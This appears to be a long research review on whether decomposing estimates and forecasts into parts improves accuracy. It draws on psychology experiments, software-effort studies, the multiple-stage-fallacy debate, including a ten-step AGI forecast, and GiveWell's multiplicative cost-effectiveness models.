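| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | ÷ 1.3 |
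| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | ÷ 50* |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | ÷ 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | ÷ 6.6* |

For the extreme targets, breaking the estimate into parts made it about four times more accurate, taking the median across six problems. This figure comes from dividing one error ratio by the other for each problem. MacGregor and Armstrong subtracted the ratios instead and reported the median difference, 19.78, as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". Subtracting doesn't show how many times more accurate the estimates became. For men's trousers, the error ratio fell from 17.38 to 10.00, a difference of 7.38, but the estimates were only 1.7 times more accurate. Accuracy improved significantly on only three of the six problems when each was tested separately.

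Subtracting the ratios also exaggerates the loss of accuracy on the moderate targets. The paper reports that the median error rose by 458%, but dividing the ratios gives a median increase of about 1.5-fold. Estimates became significantly more accurate for one of the four moderate targets and significantly less accurate for another. Combining the tests gave a significant gain in accuracy for the extreme targets and a significant loss for the moderate ones. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledged that this overstated the significance, since the same people had answered several of the problems.

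The largest gain, on car accidents, is also doubtful. The paper reports lower and upper quartiles of about 1.2 million and 63 million for the estimates by parts. Because a quarter of the answers were at or below the first figure and a quarter were at or above the second, the average error ratio has to be at least 2.7, so the reported 1.86 must be wrong if the quartiles are correct. Replacing 1.86 with 2.7 would cut the gain from 50-fold to 35-fold but would not change the median gain across the six problems.

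Extra time per problem may account for some of the gains. People making holistic estimates answered all the problems, while those using breakdowns answered half of them "because of time constraints". If the sessions were equally long, the breakdown group had about twice as much time for each problem.

The results also depend on the cutoff for "extreme". After the reanalysis, MacGregor and Armstrong changed the definition from more than seven digits to seven or more. The area of the United States has exactly seven digits, so under the old definition the second-largest gain in the experiment would have counted against the hypothesis. Whether a quantity counts as extreme also depends on the unit. The same area is about 2.3 billion acres, a ten-digit number, and MacGregor and Armstrong noted that asking for the distance from New York to San Francisco in inches would likewise produce a larger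 number. They did not settle which unit to use.

### A success and two failures

MacGregor and Armstrong also published quartiles for each problem, which help explain why some breakdowns worked. For wheat, people agreed more about each part than about the total, as the theory requires. The middle half of the holistic estimates ran from 15 million to 30 billion bushels, a factor of 2,000, while the middle half of the estimates by parts ran from 4.5 billion to 35 billion, a factor of about eight. The true figure was 4.2 billion, so most of the estimates by parts were too high, but few were wildly wrong.

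The *TV Guide* problem had an extreme target, but its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. The middle half of the holistic estimates ranged from 1.5 to 35 million, and the middle half of the estimates by parts ranged from 0.9 to 63 million. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale were almost the same, at 7.2 and 7.5 million. Breaking the problem into parts barely changed the bias and added random error. The average error ratio rose from 7.76 to 10.96, but the increase was not statistically significant.

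Decomposition reduced accuracy much more when people estimated Argentine immigration. The middle half of the holistic estimates ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which included the true figure of 2,800. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000, so more than three-quarters of them were too high. The parts were no easier to estimate than the target, and MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the errors in estimating the parts were not independent.

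The structure of the breakdown probably contributed to the bias. One component was the population of the United States, then about 250 million, so the remaining components had to reduce the answer by a factor of about 90,000. That is hard for someone who thinks in whole percentages. Decomposition was meant to avoid extreme numbers, but this breakdown replaced a moderate number with a very large one and one or more very small ones.

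### Working by parts usually raised the estimate

The quartiles also show whether people guessed too high or too low. The next table gives the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles, calculated on a logarithmic scale, as an error in orders of magnitude. A value of −1 means the midpoint was ten times too low.

| Target | Holistic | By parts |
|---|---|---|
| Half-dollar coin | −0.23 | −0.04 |
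| US presidents | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Argentine immigrants | +0.35 | +1.22 |
| Bank failures | −0.71 | +0.45 |
| Area of the US | −1.40 | +0.03 |
| *TV Guide* | −0.37 | −0.35 |
| Athletic shoes | −0.37 | +0.93 |
| Car accidents | −1.79 | −0.44 |
| Men's trousers | −1.09 | +0.71 |
| Wheat | −0.80 | +0.47 |

Holistic estimates were too low for all six extreme targets, as the pull toward a middle value predicts. The simple version of that model, in which all estimates are pulled toward the same value, fits other results less well. The true numbers of bank failures and Argentine immigrants were fairly close, at 4,004 and 2,800, but people guessed too low on the first and too high on the second. They also underestimated car accidents more than wheat, although the wheat figure is 176 times larger.

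Working by parts gave a higher midpoint for nine of the ten targets. For five of the six extreme targets, the midpoint rose by 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, while the sixth, *TV Guide*, hardly changed. In the simple model, the estimate by parts exceeds the holistic one by (1 − b)(k − 1)m, whatever the true value of the target. Such an increase helps when the holistic estimate is far too low, as with car accidents, and hurts when it is about right or already too high, as with Argentine immigration. Sometimes the increase overshoots, as with athletic shoes, where the typical estimate rose from less than half the true figure to more than eight times it. The average error ratio for shoes still fell slightly, but only because the estimates were closer together.

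"Extreme and uncertain" may therefore only roughly identify the quantities that people underestimate. That would explain why decomposition did not help with bank failures. Holistic estimates of bank failures varied more than those for *TV Guide* or car accidents, so people were clearly uncertain. But the typical estimate was too low by a factor of only about five, and decomposition raised it until it was too high by a factor of nearly three.

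### Adding up phone calls

Sums of separate estimates show the same upward shift. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000) asked 87 employees of a University of Michigan survey centre how many telephone calls they had made from work. Some answered one question about the whole period. Others answered separate questions for each month, for each half-day of a week, or for the cities they had called. The table compares the average number of calls employees reported with the average number in billing records.

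| Calls | Single question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance, six months | 12% too low | 82% too high by month; 116% too high by city |
| Local, six months | 21% too low | 189% too high by month |
| Long-distance, one week | 135% too high | 308% too high by half-day |

Each group had only 11 to 15 people with matching records, and many of the differences were not significant on their own. The clearest difference was in local calls, where the average absolute error rose from 48 calls to 154. Belli and colleagues attribute the pattern to a tendency to overestimate small categories and underestimate large ones. Asking about each month creates six smaller categories, and the overestimates add up. They cite a laboratory study in which people saw a series of shapes, and their later estimates for triangles, squares and circles added up to more than their estimate for all the shapes.

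More specific questions might still help if they prompted people to remember individual events. Belli and colleagues expected the city questions to do this better than the month questions, but the totals by city were further from the records. They suggest that people who easily remember a few calls may assume there were many more.

According to a later paper, Menon (1997) found that dividing a question into parts made people's answers more accurate for some behaviour. People kept diaries of their behaviour for a week and later answered whole or divided questions about it. The divided questions helped with irregular actions, such as drinking from a fountain, because people counted the individual occasions. They did not help with regular actions, such as washing one's hair, for which people did better by multiplying a usual rate by the length of the period.

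### Confidence fell, and so did the share of close answers

For six of the ten problems, MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people to rate their knowledge and expected accuracy from 1 to 10 before estimating. People using breakdowns rated their knowledge lower than people making holistic estimates did on all six problems, and their expected accuracy lower on five. They may have realized how much they did not know as they worked through the parts. On the number of US presidents, people making holistic estimates gave themselves a 64% chance of being within 10% of the truth, while those using a breakdown gave themselves 35%.

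Across all ten problems, people working by parts expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9.0% were. They were overconfident by 23.6 percentage points, compared with 28.0 for the holistic group. Their calibration was better only because they were less confident, since a slightly larger share of the holistic group's answers, 10.9%, were that close. Decomposition did prevent some enormous errors in this experiment.

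### When to decompose

From these results, MacGregor and Armstrong proposed a test for deciding whether to break up a question:

1. Ask people how much they know about the target, or how accurately they expect to estimate it. If the question is important, also collect holistic estimates and measure their spread.
2. If people are more uncertain than the midpoint of the scale, or the upper quartile of their estimates is more than ten times the lower, run a pretest with 20 people.
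3. Consider decomposition if the geometric mean of the highest quarter of the pretest estimates has seven or more digits.
4. Compare the spread of the holistic estimates with the spread of the component estimates and of the recombined answers. Use the holistic method if its spread is smaller, and decomposition otherwise.

The test is usable in practice because it does not require the true answer. But by the last step, the analyst has already made both kinds of estimate, so it might be better to combine them than to discard one.

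Choosing the method whose final answers are less spread out, as in step 4, gives the more accurate method for five of the six extreme targets. This isn't an independent check, since the test came out of the same experiment. The test fails for car accidents, where decomposition produced its largest reported gain. The middle half of the holistic estimates ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, a much narrower range in relative terms than that of the estimates made by parts, so the test would favor the holistic method. But the true number was 24.1 million. People agreed with each other because they made a similar error, which a test based on agreement can't detect.

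MacGregor's 2001 handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, gives similar but simpler advice. It recommends decomposition mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or more or those in an unfamiliar unit, and only when forecasters can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target. It also recommends averaging several estimates, or reconciling the results of more than one breakdown, where possible.

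The condition about accuracy follows from the theory, but a forecaster usually can't check it in advance. Confidence is easier to measure, though people in these experiments were badly overconfident. A second breakdown seems the most useful of these suggestions, because it can reveal shared error. For example, a second breakdown of Argentine immigration might have started from total immigration instead of the US population.

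### How much evidence there is

Later summaries of this research are more positive than the individual results. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that MacGregor's chapter covered three studies with 15 tests and found 42% less error under high uncertainty. The 15 tests are probably the nine extreme and uncertain problems from 1975 and 1988 and the six extreme ones from 1994. If so, the summary adds no new experiments and leaves out the moderate problems, where decomposition often made estimates less accurate. A 42% reduction in error is a 1.7-fold improvement, much less than the "20-fold" figure in the 1994 paper.

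*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) cites a review of 16 earlier studies in which decomposition always improved accuracy. Error fell by an average of 35% in the eight studies that measured the reduction. Counting results by study can hide failures on individual problems. In the 1994 experiment, people working by parts did worse on four of the ten problems, even though decomposition improved accuracy on the extreme problems as a group. Forecasting research also uses "decomposition" for quite different procedures. In their own test, Tessier and Armstrong split hotel-industry sales into current level and future change, and estimated these with statistical models and government surveys.

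MacGregor and Armstrong report that a separate study, Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), found decomposition more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, one of them the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii. That agrees with the hypothesis, but the evidence covers only three large quantities and no moderate ones for comparison. Neither Green and colleagues nor Tessier and Armstrong mention anyone repeating the 1994 problems with new participants.

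There is even less evidence that decomposition helps with very small numbers, though Green and colleagues recommend it for both very large and very small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. But the smallest target in their experiment was the 3.71-inch circumference of a coin, and the smallest in the 1975 study was the number of dropouts, 2.69 million. People might overestimate tiny numbers just as they underestimate huge ones. If so, a breakdown that raises estimates would make the error worse.

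### People who write their own breakdowns

In all the comparisons so far, the researchers supplied the breakdown, but someone estimating the circulation of a new magazine usually has to come up with their own breakdown. The small comparison in the 1975 experiment could not establish whether people do worse when they use their own breakdowns.

In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) tested whether training people to break a quantity into parts would help. They gave participants questions about facts they were unlikely to know, each with a wrong answer, and asked whether that answer was too high or too low. After four questions, the researchers taught participants to build breakdowns from facts they knew or could estimate. Judging whether an answer is too high or too low resembles checking a figure from a colleague or a newspaper. It is easier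 than producing an estimate, because a breakdown that is off by a factor of five can still show that an answer is 100 times too high.

They concluded that people can learn to build complete and useful breakdowns for checking an answer, but that mistaken beliefs about the facts used in a breakdown could seriously bias the result. The wrong US population in MacGregor and Armstrong's immigration problem was one such mistake. People can correct it by looking up the population, but not by learning how to structure an estimate.

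## Experiments on people judging probabilities and forecasting

MacGregor and Armstrong's test is whether a number has seven or more digits, so it doesn't help with probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1. For probabilities, how the parts combine matters more. Conditional decomposition, which averages probabilities, made people more accurate in two experiments. Less evidence supports multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps, and forecasters have argued about it for years.

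### Judging one event by way of another

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz and colleagues asked graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. They compared the probabilities students gave directly with probabilities calculated by conditional decomposition. Students filled in the questionnaire more than once so the researchers could see how much their answers varied. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic rule, like the Brier score. The calculated probabilities were more stable and more accurate.

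The researchers offered two explanations. Combining several judgments reduces random error, as the measurement model of Ravinder and colleagues predicts. It also makes extreme answers rarer, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the conditional probabilities. This helps overconfident people. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.95 to statements that are true only 75% of the time. Their average squared error is 0.228, and it falls to 0.190 if a calculation moves their answers to 0.80.

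An analyst might get both benefits without a breakdown. They could ask the direct question several times and average the answers, or move every direct answer some way toward 0.5. Comparing conditional decomposition with direct answers adjusted in these ways would show how much the related event itself contributes.

General-knowledge questions also differ from forecasts, because their answers already exist. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, studied 36 people forecasting real events. For combinations of events, the researchers compared the probabilities people gave directly with probabilities calculated from their answers about single events and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, and no better at distinguishing what would happen from what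 would not.

A likely reason is that people judged combinations of events about as well as single ones, so decomposition did not give them easier judgments to make. Wright and colleagues called this evidence against the "divide-and-conquer" idea behind decision analysis. They had also expected people whose probabilities were logically consistent to be more accurate, but consistency and accuracy were not closely related. Question format made a clearer difference, as 29 of the 36 participants were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from decomposition, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of multiplying probabilities in real forecasting.

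### Forecasts based on past data

The results for decomposition are better when forecasters have a record of the past. Lawrence and colleagues' 2006 review, which *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes, mentions only a few studies that compare decomposition with holistic forecasting. In one, Edmundson (1990) had people extend a series of past figures. Those who separately estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation forecast more accurately than those who extended the series as a whole. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) used series that several special events had disturbed at the same time, as when a strike and a price cut affect the same month's sales. People did better when they had to estimate the effect of each event separately.

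In time-series tasks like these, the forecaster can look for each part in the data. Someone guessing what share of exotic-animal owners would subscribe to a magazine has no comparable data. The post's author therefore doubted that we can learn much from the time-series results about multiplying probabilities for one-off events.

Lawrence and colleagues also wrote that people recommend decomposition, even without testing its accuracy, because it leaves an audit trail that makes a forecast easier to defend. They cited Goodwin and Wright's (1993) warning that decomposition can make forecasts worse if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

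Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, tried to specify in advance when splitting a time series would improve forecasts. They studied series affected by opposing forces, such as the number of car accidents, which more driving pushes up and safer cars push down. They expected splitting to help if the forces on each part all pushed in one direction and each part could be forecast fairly accurately. A forecaster can check the second condition by setting aside some of the early data and testing forecasts against it, but someone guessing at an unfamiliar quantity can't.

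The researchers made 800 forecasts for 12 yearly series, including airline revenues, cigarette production and sales of personal computers. In the nine series that met the conditions at least partly, splitting cut the typical percentage error by more than half. In the other three it made little difference. In this study, the researchers used human knowledge mainly to choose the parts, and made the forecasts by extrapolating past data.

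### How long will the work take?

Planners often estimate a project by adding up the hours for each task. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate their own working time, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. The students also gave ranges to express their uncertainty, but these were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of the students' distributions, where almost none should have been. Neither breaking the project into subtasks nor training in estimation fixed this. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did help.

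Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports that decomposition made estimates more accurate in only one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments. It also cites a study by Moløkken in which software professionals who added up estimates for individual tasks were more over-optimistic than those who estimated the whole project. Forgetting a task would have that effect, because it lowers the total.

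Jørgensen then paid a large IT company to provide seven teams of experienced staff. Each team estimated one finished or nearly finished project as a whole and another by adding up estimates for its activities. On the project that took 1,340 hours, the average error was 23% for estimates by parts and 45% for estimates of the whole. On the project that took 766 hours, the average errors were 31% and 55%. Five of the seven teams were more accurate on the project they estimated by parts. But teams had about 90 minutes for discussion when estimating by parts and about 60 when estimating the whole, which may explain some of the difference.

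The teams' ranges were no better when they estimated by parts. With each method, three of the seven ranges contained the true figure, although the teams on average gave their ranges an 86% chance of doing so. Video recordings of the discussions suggested that teams could estimate the whole accurately when they remembered a very similar project, but were poor at adjusting from less similar ones. Jørgensen therefore advised companies to estimate each activity and add up the results unless the estimators know of a very similar project.

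### The list of parts changes the answer

Breaking an estimate into parts also affects the judgments that go into it. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. They found that "unpacking" an event, or naming specific cases of it, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

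This may happen because people take the list as a hint that its items are likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having each person treat the final digit of their phone number as a number of children, then judge what share of couples have a family of that size. A digit from their own phone number gave them no hint about what was likely, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

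Unpacking can also leave the judged probability unchanged or lower it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical cases had no effect, while naming unusual ones lowered the judged probability. In related work, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from a natural cause. People may judge the whole category by the weak examples they are given. So an analyst who lists ways that a project could fail may raise or lower the judged risk, depending on which ways come to mind first.

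The number of categories also affects probability estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005) argued in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two categories, yes and no, and pulls answers toward 1/2. Asking which day will be the hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, suggests seven categories and pulls answers toward 1/7. In their five studies, the effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

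The effect is probably smaller than the early experiments suggested. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's (2003) original studies with 603 participants in the United States. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that most scenarios again showed the effect. But of the 11 effects that Ding and Feldman measured, seven were smaller than the originals, though in the same direction, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

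How much a biased probability distorts the final answer depends on how the parts are combined. Suppose someone believes there is a 0.3 chance that another publisher will buy the exotic-animal magazine, but their answers move 30% of the way toward giving every option the same probability. If the options are "bought" and "not bought", they will put the chance of a purchase at 0.36. If the options are "bought by a large publisher", "bought by a small publisher" and "not bought", their probabilities for the two kinds of purchase will total 0.41. If the magazine's chance of survival is 0.8 after a purchase and 0.4 without one, this increase raises the final answer only from 0.544 to 0.564, because both answers are weighted averages of 0.8 and 0.4.

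Lists of ways that something could happen have no such protection. If a list has ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%. Someone who finds 2% hard to take seriously and estimates 10% for each will get about 65%.

### Chains of required steps

When every step on the list has to happen, the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers the answer. The table shows the probability that all the steps happen.

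| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Calling each of ten steps 90% likely instead of 80% more than triples the estimated probability that all ten happen, though few people would see much difference between the two numbers for a single step. For all ten to have a 50% chance of happening, each must have a probability of about 93%.

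Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into multiple stages. One of his examples was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death is one day revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied to the criticism point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

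Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman replied that his did. For example, he estimated the chance that his cryonics organization would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. But Yudkowsky also argued that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied this to Kaufman's chain of about 30 probabilities. If the early steps went well against the odds, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at many later steps. Kaufman had tried to allow for such connections, but he agreed that doing so is hard and that this difficulty is a reason to take these predictions less seriously.

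The second complaint is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Kaufman had assumed revival would mean scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. He also considered reviving the body itself, but put the chance below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are toxic, so adding that route would hardly change his total. Whether a chain omits something important has to be judged case by case.

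Yudkowsky also claimed that people prefer middling probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence and hesitate to say 95%. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.95 and a cautious forecaster says 0.85 for each, multiplying them gives 0.20 instead of 0.60. Fox and Clemen's results make this plausible, because each step is a yes-or-no question, which pulls answers toward 0.5. Kaufman accepted the point. In his first version, several vague "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure for reasons he had not named, and he later reduced them.

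A skeptic can always add more steps. Kaufman said he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

Other commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because critics can use it to dismiss a chain without finding an error in it. The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are properly conditional. Van Gelder (2016) notes in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain. If so, their holistic estimates will be too high, and a lower number from a chain may be a correction.

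The dispute is therefore about how often people make these mistakes, and two or three disputed examples cannot settle that. Kaufman pointed to a more routine use, in which businesses estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step. He said this works much better than guessing the final share. A commenter on another post made a similar case for estimating a football team's chance of winning the World Cup from its chances in each match. In both examples people have plenty of data on similar past steps, unlike in Yudkowsky's and Kaufman's main examples.

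### Donald Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's other example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician and founder of FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Morris (2016) reported that Silver's team compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates who had faded. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

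Trump's win alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in 50. Yudkowsky looked instead at late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied 74%.

A made-up example shows how failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones could produce that gap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.45. Raising 0.45 to the sixth power gives 0.8%, but the true chance of passing all six stages is 5.7%, because a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong. After four successes, the chance that he is strong rises from 10% to 74%, and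 his chance of passing both remaining stages is 64%.

In this model, a low forecast in August and a high one in March are both right. That supports Yudkowsky's criticism of the later 50% figures, and also his concession that a low initial probability might not have been crazy. The market's 74% doesn't prove that 25% was a mistake, because Silver had to account for every way Trump might get through four stages, while traders in March knew how he had done it and who his remaining rivals were.

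Also, the last step in Silver's chain, a possible fight at the party convention, turned out to be unnecessary. According to Arbital, the fight never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Yudkowsky did not think that the routes omitted from the chain had mattered much in this case. But if a candidate with enough delegates is certain to pass the last step, giving that step a 50% chance halves the final estimate.

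A poll analyst made a different criticism in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*. Trump was already in first place in July 2015, and by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. The analyst argued that forecasters should have recognized him as a serious contender sometime between those dates, and that FiveThirtyEight "committed to a wrong path" with its six stages. Breaking a forecast into stages can do harm by giving the forecaster a theory to defend while the evidence changes.

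### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) knew the objections to the method when they applied it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. The paper was their entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the result if the chance of failure at every step is halved.

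| Step, given the earlier ones | Their probability | With half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
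| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and defended themselves against two of the usual criticisms. The first is that a list of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. They said that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that they firmly assumed only that it would run on conventional chips. The second is that each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. They said that they had done this, and that some of their numbers would have been very different otherwise. They thought a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does.

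Conditioning on earlier steps also lowered some of their probabilities. They expected success at those steps to make war and heavy regulation more likely, since rival countries and frightened workers would react. Yudkowsky's argument is about forecasters who underestimate how much early success improves later odds, but early success can also worsen those odds by provoking opposition. A chain of estimates that ignores this will give too high a probability.

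Their total is low mainly because of the three lowest probabilities, not the number of steps. Those three, 40%, 16% and 46%, multiply to 2.9% on their own. Two of them depend heavily on the same unknown, how much computation a human-level AI needs. If running costs fall below $25 an hour, it probably needs relatively little, so the world also needs fewer chips and less electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate for chip production to allow for such success, but 46% may still be too low if imagining that they had been surprised was as hard for them as Yudkowsky predicts.

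They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. The last column uses different numbers and raises the total 30-fold, into the judges' range. No single change looks outlandish, except perhaps the one to running costs. The answer therefore depends less on any one step than on whether the same two people were too pessimistic at all ten, and breaking the forecast into steps cannot reveal that shared error. No one can score the forecast until 2043.

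### Advice from good forecasters, and the effect of extra thought

People who defend breaking questions down often cite Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate amateurs known as superforecasters. His ten "commandments" for forecasters include breaking a problem into parts. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. But their accuracy may have come from other habits or abilities.

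It is unclear whether anyone has tested the advice by itself. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a copy of *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* under its original title, tried to recall whether researchers had tested the ten commandments one by one or only as a package. After finding the relevant paper, the commenter tentatively concluded that no randomized trial had covered them. Even a trial of the whole package would not show whether this advice helps, because any of the ten could have produced the gain.

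Another commenter there objected that a breakdown may help only by making people think for longer. Jørgensen's result is open to that objection because of the extra half-hour, and Kleinmuntz and colleagues' students also had to make several judgments for each calculated answer. A third commenter suggested a drawback of extra questions, which is that people might spend their time on someone else's sub-questions instead of dividing the problem in the way that suits their own thinking. A comparison that gave both groups the same total time would control for longer thinking and also take this drawback into account.

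## Multiplicative cost-effectiveness models in use

Charities already receive money based on long chains of multiplied estimates like the ten-step AI forecast. GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, compares programs by multiplying estimates in spreadsheets, and it treats the results as its most important guide to which programs to fund. GiveWell wrote in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) that most of its models consist mainly of estimates of a problem's burden, a program's effect on that problem, and the program's cost. It expresses the result as a multiple of the good the same money would do if given directly to poor households as cash.

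### A model of mosquito nets

The table shows GiveWell's simplified model of an Against Malaria Foundation campaign to hand out insecticide-treated nets in Uganda. The last column gives GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentiles, meaning its researchers thought the true value had a 50% chance of lying between them.

| Factor | Best guess | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 to $30 |
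| Years of protection | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Malaria death rate among under-fives | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 51% | 45% to 58% |
| Added for deaths prevented at older ages | 15% | 10% to 25% |
| Added for higher incomes later in life | 71% | 37% to 102% |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +38% | +26% to +51% |
| Problems with the charity's work | −4% | −10% to 0% |
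| Money that replaces other funders' money | −33% | −58% to −14% |
| Result, as a multiple of cash | 18 | 7 to 27 |

The first four rows put the cost of preventing one young child's death, before any adjustments, at $22 / (2.0 × 0.006 × 0.51), or about $3,600. In its version, GiveWell also states that $1 million reaches 65,838 young children, but at $22 each it would reach only about 45,000. GiveWell had partly copied the table from an unfinished model and warned that the final numbers might differ slightly.

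The ranges show where more research would help most. If the nine factors are independent and the width of each range is measured on a logarithmic scale, the malaria death rate accounts for about half of the variance in the result, and the reaction of other funders for about a fifth. The share of deaths that nets prevent, which is the factor that randomized trials have studied most directly, accounts for less than 3%.

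As of July 2026, *Malaria Consortium* (GiveWell, 2026) gives cost-effectiveness estimates for net campaigns of 9 to 23 times GiveWell's benchmark, depending on the place.

### What multiplying best guesses yields

Suppose a charity distributes 40 water filters for every $1,000 it spends. Each filter serves 5 people, and 10% of them use it. Each user would otherwise fall ill twice a year, and the filter prevents 25% of those illnesses. Multiplying these numbers gives 10 illnesses prevented per year for every $1,000.

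Suppose each of these five numbers is a median with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The variances add, so the product has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.7. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, a factor of about 13, so it runs from 0.8 illnesses to about 127.

If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean of the product is 3.3 times its median, or 33 illnesses. The upper half of the range stretches much further from the median than the lower half, and this pulls up the average. "Best guess" is therefore ambiguous, and multiplication magnifies the ambiguity:

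| What the analyst enters as a best guess | One factor, relative to its median | Product of five | Illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | 1.27 | 3.3 | 33 |

The most likely value and the mean differ twofold for a single factor, which few people would notice in their own guesses, but 36-fold for the product. A donor who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, and GiveWell accepts that all its inputs should in theory be means. It added percentiles partly to make its researchers consider whether they had entered means.

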